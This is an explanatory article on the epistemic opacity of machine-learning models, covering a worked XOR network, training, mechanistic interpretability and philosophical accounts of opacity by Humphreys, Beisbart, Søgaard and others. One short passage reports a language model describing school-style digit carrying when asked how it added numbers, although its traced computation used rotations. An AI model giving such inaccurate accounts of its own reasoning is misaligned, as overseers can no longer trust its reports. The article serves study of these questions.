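# Epistemic opacity of machine-learning models: whether very many learned parameters can be understood

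## What a learned model is and what can be read from it

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numbers, called parameters or weights, that a training procedure has set. Neural networks are the most widespread kind of model, and those behind today's chatbots have billions or even trillions of parameters. Anyone with a model's file can read every parameter, yet the people who build these models often cannot say why a model gives a particular answer. Philosophers call this epistemic opacity. Paul Humphreys defines a process as opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements of the process that matter for what people use it to show.

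Researchers can read every parameter of a language model and record what each internal component does while the model processes a prompt. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares this to having a perfect map of a person's brain and an electrode on every neuron, but adds that the numbers still "don't add up to an explanation". Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that outsiders are often surprised and alarmed to learn that developers do not understand how their own AI systems work. Anthropic's research page, *Transformer Circuits Thread*, likewise says in its first sentence that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

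### A network with nine parameters

A network small enough to work through by hand shows what the numbers in a model do. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) gives one with two inputs, x1 and x2, each of which is 0 or 1. The network should compute the logical function "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise.

The building block is the unit, or neuron. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and adds one more constant, the bias. It then applies a simple function to the sum, and the result is the unit's activation. The function here is ReLU (short for rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive number as it is and turns a negative number into 0. Units come in layers, each of which takes its inputs from the layer before. The XOR network has a hidden layer of two units, h1 and h2,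 and an output layer of one unit, y:

h1 = ReLU(1·x1 + 1·x2 + 0)

h2 = ReLU(1·x1 + 1·x2 − 1)

y = ReLU(1·h1 − 2·h2 + 0)

These lines contain six weights and three biases. All nine are parameters (people in the field often say "weights" for the whole set), and together they fix what the network does. When both inputs are 1, the first hidden unit computes 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 and the second computes 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. ReLU leaves both unchanged. The output unit then computes 2 − 2·1 = 0, which is the right answer. The other cases go the same way:

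| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, the second hidden unit's sum is −1, and ReLU turns it into 0. Without ReLU, the three lines of the calculation would reduce to one, y = 2 − x1 − x2, and the output for two zeros would be 2. Other weights would not fix this, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum. A weighted sum with a cut-off divides the plane of possible inputs along a straight line, and no straight line separates (0, 1) and (1, 0) from (0, 0) and (1, 1). Researchers call the bend that ReLU puts into the calculation a nonlinearity. Without nonlinearities, extra layers would add nothing to a network.

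We can also explain why this network works. The first hidden unit counts the inputs that are on. The second stays at 0 unless both are on, and the output unit subtracts it twice, which cancels the count of two. Both hidden units depend on the inputs only through their sum, so the output rises from 0 to 1 as the sum increases from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 as the sum increases from 1 to 2, and stays at 0 for larger sums. Anyone who understands this can predict the output for untried inputs. For example, two inputs of 0.5 will give 1, and inputs of 3 and 4 will give 0.

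That explanation describes how the parameters work together and is not found in any single parameter. Doubling the two weights that lead into h1 and halving the weight that leads out of it changes the list of nine numbers but leaves the outputs exactly the same.

### How training sets the parameters

Jurafsky and Martin wrote down the nine values. Nobody knows good values in advance for a network of useful size, so developers start with random ones and use an algorithm to improve them.

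Suppose the weight from h2 to the output were −1 instead of −2. With both inputs at 1, the output would be 2 − 1 = 1, but the right answer is 0. A loss function measures this error as a number that training reduces. If the loss is the square of the error, it is 1 here. The algorithm then uses calculus to find how fast the loss changes as the weight changes. The rate here is 2, so a tiny increase in the weight raises the loss by twice as much. The algorithm therefore lowers the weight by that rate times a small step size. With a step size of 0.1, the weight goes from −1 to −1.2, the output drops to 0.8 and the loss to 0.64. Each repetition removes a fifth of the remaining error, and the weight approaches −2.

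This procedure is called gradient descent. In practice it adjusts all the parameters together, using rates that backpropagation computes by working backwards from the loss through every layer. For a language model, the training data is a very large body of text and the task is to predict the next word. In Jurafsky and Martin's account, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. Developers run this prediction task trillions of times, then usually train the model further on examples of how a chatbot should respond.

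The training procedure is not mysterious. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, point out that students in a first machine-learning course often have to program backpropagation themselves. But the loss depends only on the model's outputs, so two sets of parameters that predict equally well have the same loss, even if a person could name the roles of the hidden units in only one of them. Amodei, borrowing a phrase from Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, says such systems are "grown more than they are built". He contrasts them with ordinary software. A food delivery app lets its user tip the driver because a programmer wrote that feature, whereas nobody wrote the steps by which a language model summarises a financial document.

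### The same picture with trillions of parameters

A language model uses the same kinds of operations as the XOR network. It converts each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers, passes these through many layers of weighted sums and nonlinearities, and produces a probability for every word that could come next. Most current models are transformers, which add a mechanism called attention for combining information from different positions in the text, but their arithmetic is still mostly multiplication and addition.

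Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the developer's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* (2026). The Chinese technology news desk 凤凰网科技 reported in *Kimi K3正式开源* (2026) that the model contains 896 "experts", blocks of parameters that it can switch in or out, and uses only 16 of them for each piece of text. Each multiplication in Kimi K3 is as easy to follow as those in the XOR network. But for most of what the model does, nobody has published an explanation like the one for that network, where one unit counts the inputs and another cancels the count of two.

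### Access, running and understanding

A reader can see the XOR network's parameters, run the network, and explain why it does what it does. With a large model, a person may be able to see the parameters but not run the model, or run it without seeing them. Even someone who can do both may not be able to explain the model's behavior.

Access means being able to read the parameters. Moonshot AI published those of Kimi K3 so that developers can download, modify and host the model, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI to make Kimi K3 available for public download* (2026) explains. Even at half a byte each, its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than the working memory of a home computer, so someone who has the whole file may still be unable to run the model. Subscribers to a commercial chatbot can use a model without seeing its parameters.

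A well-equipped laboratory can find out what a model will output for any prompt by running it, and can log every activation along the way. In one sense that log is a complete account of how the output came about. But it doesn't show which of the billions of operations mattered to the output, what they contributed, or what the model would do with a different prompt. In *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, Gyges describes asking the chatbot Claude for a poem about bees in a particular metre. Gyges could explain a good deal about the result. The poem was in that metre because the request specified it, and the training data contained poems, writing about bees, and poems about bees. But Gyges could not say how the matrices of parameters produced those particular lines.

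Asking a model how it reached an answer does not solve the problem, because its explanation may not describe the computation it performed. Gyges reports that researchers traced how a language model adds two numbers and found that it represents them as positions on a circle or helix and combines rotations. But when asked how it got the sum, the model described carrying digits, as taught in school.

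Duede and Davey's main example shows that people can understand a computation even when it is too long to do by hand. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Their program checked 1,834 basic cases and took more than a month. No mathematician could do all those steps by hand, but Appel and Haken could say at any moment which case the program was on and what it was doing there, because it followed a method they would have used themselves. Duede and Davey then imagine a neural network trained to recognise which maps can be coloured with four colours, and suppose it has never been wrong in testing. Its owner could say which map it was processing, but not how it was judging the map. The owner could also inspect the parameters,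 but Duede and Davey call the transparency this gives "numerically trivial".

### Secrecy and the "black box"

Engineers call a device a black box when they can observe only its inputs and outputs. The term fits a commercial chatbot as its customers see it, but it is misleading for a model whose parameters are available, because researchers can inspect and change anything inside. They can overwrite a parameter, or record some activations under one prompt and paste them into the model's processing of another. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers have used this technique to locate where a model stores certain facts. But even with strong evidence that a concept sits in one part of a model, editing a different part sometimes alters the concept too. The term "black box" is more useful for describing methods, and Lindsey (2026) uses it this way in *Interpretability team priorities update*.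 Black-box methods rely on a model's outputs and written reasoning, while white-box methods inspect its activations.

Secrecy is a different problem, which a company can end by publishing its model's parameters. Moonshot AI did so with Kimi K3, and also released a technical report and some of its training infrastructure, but downloading the model did not give anyone an explanation of its behaviour. Staff at companies with private models already have full access, and some of the plainest admissions that these models are not understood come from them. Gyges notes that this is odd, because people normally reverse-engineer a product when its maker will not tell them how it works, whereas here the makers are reverse-engineering their own product. Conversely, a bank's software may be closed to every customer but perfectly clear to the programmers who wrote it.

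Secrecy hinders research on opacity. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous forum writer testingthewaters (2026) regrets that outsiders cannot tell whether techniques that work on open models also work on models whose designs are not public.

### Mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability tries to supply the missing explanations by finding the internal parts and steps that cause a trained network's behaviour. Nelson Elhage and colleagues, quoted by testingthewaters, compared the work to turning a program's machine code back into source code that a person can read. The field began with image models, and Amodei describes an early finding from them, a unit that responds to cars partly by detecting wheels underneath. Research later moved to language models, and for years Anthropic's team aimed eventually to understand a network's mechanisms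 in full. Lindsey and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) explain that this team and its counterpart at Google DeepMind have since turned towards problems whose solutions would be useful sooner.

Specialists differ widely on how far the work has got. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a long essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. Both could be true, because researchers could know what each neuron responds to without knowing how all the neurons together produce an answer.

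The disagreement involves some questions that no single experiment settles. Is a model opaque simply because it has very many parameters, or could the parameters be orderly enough to have a description far shorter than the full list? If such a description exists, would a person who had it understand the model, and how could anyone else check that it accurately describes what the model computes?

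## What it means for a model to be epistemically opaque

Humphreys, a philosopher of science, developed the idea of epistemic opacity while writing about computer simulations. In *Extending Ourselves* (2004), he called the path from a simulation's first state to its last opaque because most of the steps are "not open to direct inspection and verification". *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2009) gives the more general definition that philosophers now usually quote. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t exactly when X does not know at t "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the ...".

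Under this definition, a process is opaque to a particular knower at a particular time, because one person may know what another does not, and people learn. The XOR network is opaque to a student who has just seen its nine numbers. It stops being opaque to that student once they work out what the two hidden units do, although the network has not changed.

Opacity in this sense is a property of processes, so strictly speaking, a file of parameters cannot be opaque. Humphreys similarly points out that code in a file becomes a simulation only when a machine runs it. Calling a model opaque is therefore shorthand for a claim about the computation that turns a prompt into an answer, or about the training that set the parameters. A person may understand one of these much better than the other.

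Humphreys also defines a stronger notion, essential opacity. A process is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements of the process. X can overcome ordinary opacity by studying the process, but overcoming essential opacity would require a change in X's nature.

### From simulations to neural networks

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* defines a computer simulation, in the narrow sense, as a program that works out, step by step, how a mathematical model approximately behaves. Scientists often use simulations when they cannot solve a model's equations with pen and paper. Humphreys argues that before the 1940s, people could follow the steps from a theory to its predictions, even if they had to divide the work among many colleagues. Then scientists began to run calculations on electronic computers,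 which took so many steps so quickly that no person or group could reproduce them in practice. Humphreys concludes that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans.

He also quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg's remark that a computer tracking every molecule in a glass of water would produce a "mountain of computer tape" in which nobody would know how to find turbulence or temperature. A scientist can have a complete record of a computation's steps without learning what they wanted to know.

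Neural networks pose a difficulty that many simulations do not. In a climate simulation, a number halfway through the calculation may stand for the temperature of a block of air, because scientists gave it that meaning when they wrote the program. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, point out that machine-learning models usually contain no such explicit representations of physical quantities. Rafael Alvarado and Humphreys (2017) introduced the term "representational opacity" for this problem in *Big Data, Thick Mediation, and Representational Opacity*. In their sense, a representation is opaque if people cannot examine, interpret and understand how it represents the states of a system. It is also opaque if they cannot do this for the rules that lead from one state to the next.

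In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) explains how Humphreys applied the idea to deep neural networks, which have many layers. Their representations are implicit, so a researcher has to infer what they refer to, often without knowing how. They are also distributed, meaning that many units together represent one feature and each unit helps to represent many features. In the simpler XOR network, by contrast, the first hidden unit does one job that has a name. Ratti's own example comes from psychiatry. A psychiatrist who prepares brain scans for a model by hand might choose to measure cortical thickness, but a network that constructs its own features may rely on quantities that mean nothing to a psychiatrist. Alvarado and Humphreys ask whether some of these representations will always be unknowable.

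### Four hard cases

Suppose someone types 17 × 23 into a pocket calculator and reads 391. Most users cannot say what the circuits did, so if those steps matter, the calculation is opaque to them. It need not be opaque to the engineer who designed the chip, and a determined user could study the design. But a user can also confirm the answer by long multiplication without learning anything about the chip. Whether the calculator is opaque to this user depends on whether they still need to know about the circuits. Humphreys notes that philosophers have long debated the same question about scientific instruments.

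The proof of the four colour theorem raises a similar problem on a larger scale. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the proof is not surveyable, because mathematicians cannot check it definitively by hand. If every step of Appel and Haken's computer program is a relevant element, the proof is essentially opaque to humans. Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Appel and Haken did survey all the cases, using a computer. On that view, the relevant elements might be the method, the list of cases and the correctness of the program, all of which people can know. Humphreys allows that one mathematician may treat a step as part of a proof's justification while another finds it too trivial to count.

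In 1955 the RAND Corporation published a book of a million random digits for researchers who needed random samples. Nobody can take in the whole book, but its length does not make looking up a digit opaque. A reader finds the right page and line and reads the digit printed there. Those steps fully explain the result, so the reader knows every relevant element of the process. Someone who doubts that the digits are random is interested in a different process, the one that generated them, and would have to learn about RAND's equipment.

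The last case is a radiologist who judges that a scan shows cancer. Colleagues cannot observe the steps that led to this judgement, and the radiologist may not know them either. An essay on the group blog Crooked Timber (2026) accepts that human minds are often opaque to each other in Humphreys's sense, and partly opaque to themselves. In a comment on Schliesser's *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026), the philosopher Kenny Easwaran suggested that much of the opacity in relying on a language model is of the same kind as in relying on a human expert. Another reader objected that people have far more experience of one another than of AI, and that many users expect to need no training period and nothing like peer review. This is a good reason to trust radiologists more than language models, but it does not make a radiologist's reasoning any less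 opaque.

### Which elements are relevant?

In all four cases the verdict depends on which elements count as relevant, and Humphreys says only that this varies with the kind of process. If every element counts, nearly everything is opaque. A sceptical reader of Schliesser's post asked whether the term also applies to refrigerators, mountain bikes and X-ray machines, since most people cannot say how any of them work. Even the XOR network would be opaque. It computes an output with only six multiplications, six additions and three uses of ReLU, but a computer carries out each of these by switching many transistors, and nobody knows what every transistor did.

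Schliesser replied that opacity is relative to the person responsible and so depends on the circumstances. Another reader proposed testing for opacity by asking whether the relevant experts can work out why a system failed. They usually can for a refrigerator or a bicycle, and often can for an aircraft, partly because manufacturers install flight recorders for this purpose. Schliesser argues that investigators may establish that a language model's output contributed to a disaster and still be unsure which internal states produced that output.

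Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, turns the worry about relevance into a dilemma. If we divide a simulation into a few large elements, such as the state of the model at each date, the elements are clearly relevant. But scientists can know them all from the output, so the simulation isn't opaque. If we instead divide it into single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. If they are not all relevant, the simulation again isn't opaque. "Relevant" also can't mean "of interest to the person concerned", since a process would then become transparent to anyone who lost interest in it. Beisbart adds that Humphreys does not explain what knowing an element involves, which could be knowing that it exists, what it does, or whether its result is correct.

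One repair defines relevance in terms of justification. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek (2018) call a process opaque to a person who cannot access and survey all the steps of the justification it provides. In Beisbart's summary, a simulation is opaque if people cannot check its correctness by hand. This avoids the dilemma because the whole calculation is too long to check, however we divide it into steps.

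But Beisbart thinks the repair is too narrow, and imagines a "super-scientist" called Susan who has checked every step of a simulation. Susan knows that a variable was above 0.8 at one step and above 1 at the next. She may still not see that the first fact helped to cause the second, or know what would have happened if one step had gone differently. On a smaller scale, a student can check all fifteen operations of the XOR network for the inputs 1 and 1 without noticing what the second hidden unit is for.

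### Opacity as difficulty of understanding

Beisbart therefore starts again from the everyday meaning of "opaque" as hard to see through or understand. On this account, a method is opaque to the degree that average scientists find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. Following the philosopher Alison Hills, Beisbart holds that someone who understands an outcome can infer how it would differ from a different starting point, and which starting points would have led to a different outcome.

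Beisbart's example is HadCM3, a climate model from the British Met Office, which predicted that the average sea level would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Climate scientists can know why the model gave that figure, because they know its starting conditions and equations and can gather good evidence that the program solved the equations closely enough. But they cannot readily infer how a different treatment of clouds would have affected the figure, or what change would have produced 0.32 metres instead. They can run the model again with altered settings, but this takes a lot of computing time, and Beisbart counts that difficulty as part of the opacity.

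This account fits both the calculator and the radiologist. Anyone who knows the rules of multiplication understands why the display shows 391 and can infer that 17 × 24 would give 408, without knowing anything about circuits. The radiologist's judgement remains opaque because colleagues cannot tell how a slightly different scan would have changed it. The account also allows for degrees of opacity, so it does not treat refrigerators and language models as equally opaque.

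A drawback of Beisbart's account, however, is that a model that was very hard to understand at first still counts as opaque after researchers have explained it. This is because Beisbart measures the difficulty for scientists who have just built a method and applied it for the first time, and deliberately leaves out people who have since come to understand it better. Humphreys's definition includes a time, so a process can stop being opaque to someone. Both usages are reasonable, but a report of progress in interpretability may contradict the claim that a model is opaque in Humphreys's sense without contradicting it in Beisbart's.

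Other philosophers limit what is relevant according to what a model is used for. Ratti argues this against Humphreys with an example from cancer research. Biologists who want to know the mechanism of a cancer need to match the parts of a model to biological parts and processes, which Ratti considers impossible with the best-performing models. Biologists who only want to sort tumours into types can compare the model's results with clinical and laboratory measurements, so its inner workings matter much less to them.

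Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, describes a case from knot theory. Researchers trained a network to predict one property of a knot, its signature, from the knot's geometric properties. The network was right about 78% of the time, against 25% for guessing. The researchers then identified the three geometric properties that most affected its predictions and used them to formulate a conjecture. The proof of the final theorem does not rely on the network, so mathematicians can accept the theorem without understanding the network.

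These examples show that opacity is often harmless, but they do not make the models easier to understand. Ratti also points out that people choose a model's training data and decide how to measure its success. These choices give scientists some control over the model, but a researcher who made all of them could still be unable to say what its internal quantities represent. The reliabilism that Buijsman and Durán describe implies that a reliable model can justify belief even when nobody knows its steps, and Sullivan (2022) argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that such a model can help people understand the world. Both claims are separate from whether anyone understands the model itself.

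### Five later distinctions

Since 2016, several writers have divided opacity, or its opposite, transparency, into kinds. Their terms overlap, but they were often asking different questions.

Jenna Burrell (2016) asked why people affected by an algorithm often lack "any concrete sense of how or why" it classified them as it did (quoted in Beisbart). Burrell gave three sources of this opacity. Companies and governments keep algorithms secret, most people lack the technical training to read them, and machine learning at a useful scale produces procedures that do not fit human ways of reasoning. Education can remove the second source, but the third affects even experts with full access to the algorithm.

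Zachary Lipton (2016) distinguished three senses in which a model can be transparent. A model is simulatable if a person can work through all of it in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. John Zerilli later drew a similar line between models that people can grasp all at once and models that they can only inspect part by part. Lipton's third sense, "algorithmic transparency", is about the learning algorithm and covers, for example, whether we can prove that training will reach a good solution. We usually cannot prove this for neural networks. Training can fail, for example, if both hidden units of the XOR network start with strongly negative biases. ReLU then turns their sums into 0 for all four pairs of inputs, so small changes to their weights have no effect on the loss and gradient descent never improves them.

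Kathleen Creel (2020) distinguished three kinds of transparency in complex computer programs. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm the whole program carries out, structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm, and run transparency is knowledge of what happened in a particular run, including the data and hardware. A complete log of a language model's activations contributes to run transparency but may add nothing to functional transparency. Duede holds that deep networks lack functional and structural transparency because the algorithm develops during training, but this cannot be the whole reason. If gradient descent had found the nine values of the XOR network, we could explain the network just as well as we can now.

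Florian Boge (2022) asked what is special about deep learning, and distinguished how a network changes in response to data from what it has learned. A researcher may know exactly how gradient descent works without knowing that a network is detecting cancer from irrelevant information accidentally included in the images.

Anders Søgaard, a computer scientist who also works in philosophy, distinguishes two kinds of opacity in neural networks. A model is inference-opaque if experts cannot tell by inspecting it why, in general, it gives the outputs it does for its inputs. It is training-opaque if they cannot tell by inspecting it how the training data led to its parameters. Søgaard argues that size alone is enough to make a model inference-opaque, but not training-opaque. Even a network with two parameters can be training-opaque if it was trained on examples in a random order that nobody recorded.

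The table applies these terms to the XOR network, on the assumption that gradient descent found its parameters.

| Author | Term | Question | Answer for the XOR network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burrell | Secrecy | Is someone withholding the model? | No. Anyone can read all nine parameters. |
| Burrell | Technical illiteracy | Does the person lack the training to read it? | Yes, if the person has never heard of ReLU. |
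| Burrell | Scale and character of machine learning | Does the model defeat experts who have full access? | No. |
| Lipton | Simulatability | Can a person work through the whole model? | Yes, in fifteen operations. |
| Lipton | Decomposability | Does each part have an intuitive meaning? | Each unit does, but a single weight means little alone. |
| Lipton | Algorithmic transparency | Do we know that training will succeed? | No. From some starting values it gets stuck. |
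| Creel | Functional transparency | What algorithm does the system carry out? | It counts the inputs that are on and cancels a count of two. |
| Creel | Structural transparency | How does the system realise the algorithm? | h1 holds the count; h2 and the weight of −2 cancel it. |
| Creel | Run transparency | What happened on this occasion? | For inputs 1 and 1, the log has h1 = 2, h2 = 1, y = 0. |
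| Boge | How-opacity | How did training change the function? | Nobody can tell from the nine numbers. |
| Boge | What-opacity | What did the model learn? | The output is 1 when exactly one input is on. |
| Søgaard | Inference-opacity | Why does this input give this output? | Experts can say. |
| Søgaard | Training-opacity | How did the data produce these parameters? | Experts cannot say from the parameters alone. |

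So even this network is transparent in most respects and opaque in others. When people say that nobody understands large language models, they usually mean inference-opacity or the closely related lack of functional transparency.

### Opaque now and opaque in principle

To say that nobody can explain why a model gives a particular answer can mean that nobody can explain it yet, or that no human ever could. *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* (San Pedro 2020) calls Humphreys's ordinary notion "weak" opacity to distinguish it from essential opacity. *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon* (Boge and Grünke 2019) makes a related distinction between fundamental opacity and contingent kinds that people may be able to overcome.

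Writers sometimes blur this difference. Duede says that Humphreys calls a process opaque when it is impossible for a scientist to know all the relevant factors, and Søgaard quotes Duede's sentence as Humphreys's own, but the sentence describes essential opacity. By that standard, a model would not be opaque merely because nobody understands it today.

"Impossible" here means impossible for beings with human memory, speed and lifespans. Humphreys dismisses the idea that people could "in principle" do a simulation's work by hand, and he calls a computer that calculates everything in no time "a philosophical fantasy". By this measure, nobody could know all 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3 one by one, whatever researchers discover about the model, because reading them at one per second would take almost 89,000 years.

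But a person may not need to know them one by one. Two of Humphreys's critics, Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, compared an ordinary pendulum with a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from another. The double pendulum's equations are so hard that scientists have to solve them numerically, step by step. Frigg and Reiss asked what would change if mathematicians invented new functions that solved such equations exactly. Humphreys answered that the opacity would disappear. The step-by-step calculation would be just as long, but nobody would have to follow it to understand the result. A process that looks essentially opaque may therefore look that way only because the right mathematics has not been developed yet. Beisbart reports a more practical objection from Julian Newman (2016), who argues that the opacity of simulations is not essential because programmers may be able to avoid it by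 constructing their software well.

Whether a model is opaque also depends on whether the knower may use tools. Teller accepted that Appel and Haken could survey their cases by computer, and some philosophers hold that a person and a machine together can count as a single knower. Beisbart leaves the question open. A broader view of the knower would make many more elements accessible, but Weinberg's mountain of tape illustrates that having a record of every element is not enough.

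AI developers admit that they do not understand their models. This is good evidence that the models are opaque now, but weak evidence that no human could ever understand them, since the developers are still finding explanations. Showing that a model is essentially opaque would require an argument about human limits that holds whatever researchers discover. The most common such argument starts from the number of parameters.

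## The argument that too many parameters make a model opaque

Nobody can read a trillion numbers, let alone keep them in mind while working out what they do together. Many researchers therefore attribute the opacity of neural networks to their size. Søgaard (2024) defends this view in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* by comparing size with four other properties that writers have proposed as causes.

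The five properties are size, continuity, nonlinearity, instrumentality and incrementality. Size is the number of parameters. A network is continuous if it computes with quantities that can take any value, rather than with symbols such as "yes" and "no". Functions like ReLU make it nonlinear. "Instrumentality" is Søgaard's term for hidden units having no meaning assigned in advance. Incrementality means that training adjusts the parameters after each small batch of examples, so their final values can depend on the order of the batches.

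Søgaard asks which of these properties is enough by itself to make a model inference-opaque, meaning that experts cannot explain its outputs by inspecting it. The answer affects which remedies are worth trying. For example, some researchers have built networks whose weights can take only two values, but this will not make a network transparent if continuity does not cause opacity.

### Søgaard's test

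Søgaard tests whether a property makes models opaque by taking a small model that everyone finds transparent and adding the property "in the most natural way". If the model turns opaque, the property is sufficient for opacity. He rejects the reverse test, which removes the property from an opaque network to see whether the network becomes clear. A network may be opaque for several reasons at once, so removing one may not be enough, just as shortening a book's sentences will not make it easy to read if its topic is also hard.

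Søgaard starts from two kinds of model. One is the decision tree, a flowchart of questions that an algorithm has learned from data. His example sorts coloured shapes, putting red cylinders and blue boxes in class 1 and red boxes and blue cylinders in class 0. (If "red" and "box" each count as 1, this is the XOR function again.) Anyone can follow the tree by asking first about the colour and then about the shape.

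A Naive Bayes classifier stores how common each feature is in each class and combines these frequencies as if the features were independent. In Søgaard's example, with a misprint corrected, 90% of the objects in class 1 and 50% of those in class 0 are boxes, and the rest are cylinders. If the classes are equally common, a box is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as likely to belong to class 1 as to class 0, and a cylinder is 0.5/0.1 = 5 times as likely to belong to class 0 as to class 1. With several features, the model multiplies such ratios, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. A Naive Bayes classifier is therefore a linear model, because it adds up a weight for each feature present.

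### Continuity, nonlinearity and hidden variables

Small naive Bayes classifiers compute with continuous quantities and are easy to understand, so continuity is not sufficient for opacity. Søgaard also describes a decision tree that tests whether a person is above a certain height and older than 15. Height and age are continuous too, and the tree is easy to understand. This example answers the objection that probabilities may be a special case because people have everyday intuitions about them.

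Decision trees also rule out nonlinearity as the source of opacity, since the tree for coloured shapes is nonlinear and perfectly clear. Søgaard compares ReLU to a simple tax system, in which a different rule applies above a threshold. He then chains two threshold rules. The first turns a number x into 3x + 4 if x is above 30, and the second turns the result y into 4y + 3 if y is above 15. Otherwise, each rule leaves its input unchanged. With a little algebra, a reader can reduce the chain to three cases. Numbers up to 15 stay the same, those above 15 and up to 30 become 4x + 3, and larger ones become 12x + 19.

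The argument that hidden variables don't make a model opaque rests on an analogy with physics. To compute an object's momentum, we multiply its mass by its velocity, and mass is the product of volume and density. A hidden unit that combines two inputs is no harder to understand than mass, and a small decision tree stays transparent even if one of its questions is about mass.

Understanding one ReLU, or one combination of two inputs, does not mean that a person can understand thousands of them together. Søgaard accepts this objection but attributes the difficulty to size. This stretches the meaning of "size", which he introduces as the number of parameters. In a footnote he accepts that parameters are not all alike. Some problems with N inputs need 2^(N−1) + 1 parameters in a network with one hidden layer, which is 524,289 for 20 inputs. A deeper network can solve the same problem with a number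 of parameters that grows in proportion to N. The deeper network is smaller, but its parameters interact more, so it may not be easier to understand.

### The case for size

Søgaard's argument about size has three premises:

1. To say on inspection why a model gives its outputs, a person must become familiar with its parameters and keep them in mind while reconstructing the calculation.
2. Nobody can do this if there are too many parameters.
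3. Modern neural networks have far too many.

It follows that modern networks are inference-opaque. The second and third premises are hard to deny. A person reading one parameter per second would need about 222 years to read seven billion parameters, a modest number for a language model today, and about 31,700 years to read a trillion.

Søgaard adds that people may struggle even to tell whether two networks compute the same function. If we swap the two hidden units of the XOR network, along with their weights and biases, the list of nine numbers changes but every output stays the same. Ten interchangeable units can appear in 10 × 9 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 orders. This makes it hard for a person to compare two printed lists, but a computer makes the comparison much easier because it can put both sets of units into a standard order, for example by sorting them by their first weight.

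He then applies his test to an imagined Naive Bayes classifier with a million or a billion parameters. He expects many researchers to call it transparent, because its features do not interact and a person can examine them one at a time. He disagrees, because some problems have no "sparse solution", meaning that no small set of features accounts for the answer. Suppose a classifier judges whether film reviews are favourable. A 100-word review might contain eight positive words and four negative ones, and we can explain the result by saying that the eight outweigh the four. At the same rate, a 5,000-word review would contain 400 positive words and 200 negative ones, and nobody could keep them all in mind.

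But in this example, the review is what grows. A classifier with a billion parameters uses only a few of them on a 50-word review, so its output is as easy to explain as a small classifier's. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) makes a similar point about decision trees, whose total size can grow much faster than the number of steps needed for one prediction. A balanced tree with over a billion end points needs only 30 yes-or-no questions to reach any of them, so a person could follow any single decision in a few minutes.

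Søgaard can reply that his definition concerns why a model gives its outputs in general, and that following one path through a tree does not show what the other paths do. It is reasonable to demand this general understanding. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, likewise distinguishes understanding a model's behaviour as a whole from understanding single predictions. Lipton also partly supports Søgaard, because he thinks a very large linear model or a very deep decision tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

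Søgaard concludes that, of the five properties, only size is sufficient for inference-opacity. He finds that incremental training can cause a separate problem, training-opacity, but that size does not, because each parameter of even a huge Naive Bayes model is a simple statistic of the training data. He admits he has not proved that size is the only possible source of inference-opacity. But he has found no small model in the literature that is inference-opaque, and he proposes the "bold empirical hypothesis" that there are none.

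### Zerilli's alternative: linear models stay intelligible

Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions* (2022), thinks that large linear models and neural networks are hard to understand for different reasons. He calls a model fathomable if a person can take it in all at once, which is what Lipton calls simulatable. A model is intelligible if a person can inspect it part by part, even if it is too large to take in whole. A linear model with very many inputs is intelligible but not fathomable, because only the limits of human memory and attention prevent a person from taking it in whole. Deep networks are neither fathomable nor intelligible, but merely "tractable", in that a computer can carry out every step.

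Räz explains that linear models are easy to inspect because their inputs do not interact, and a given change in one input always has the same effect on the output. A person can find the effect of raising input 312 by 1 by reading only weight 312, even if the model has a million other weights. In the XOR network, by contrast, switching on the first input raises the output by 1 if the second input is off and lowers it by 1 if the second is on. With ten on-or-off inputs, a person has to learn only ten separate effects to understand a linear model, but a model in which all the inputs interact may behave differently for each of 1,024 combinations. Räz still thinks that a linear model becomes less interpretable as inputs are added, because people gradually lose their overall picture of it.

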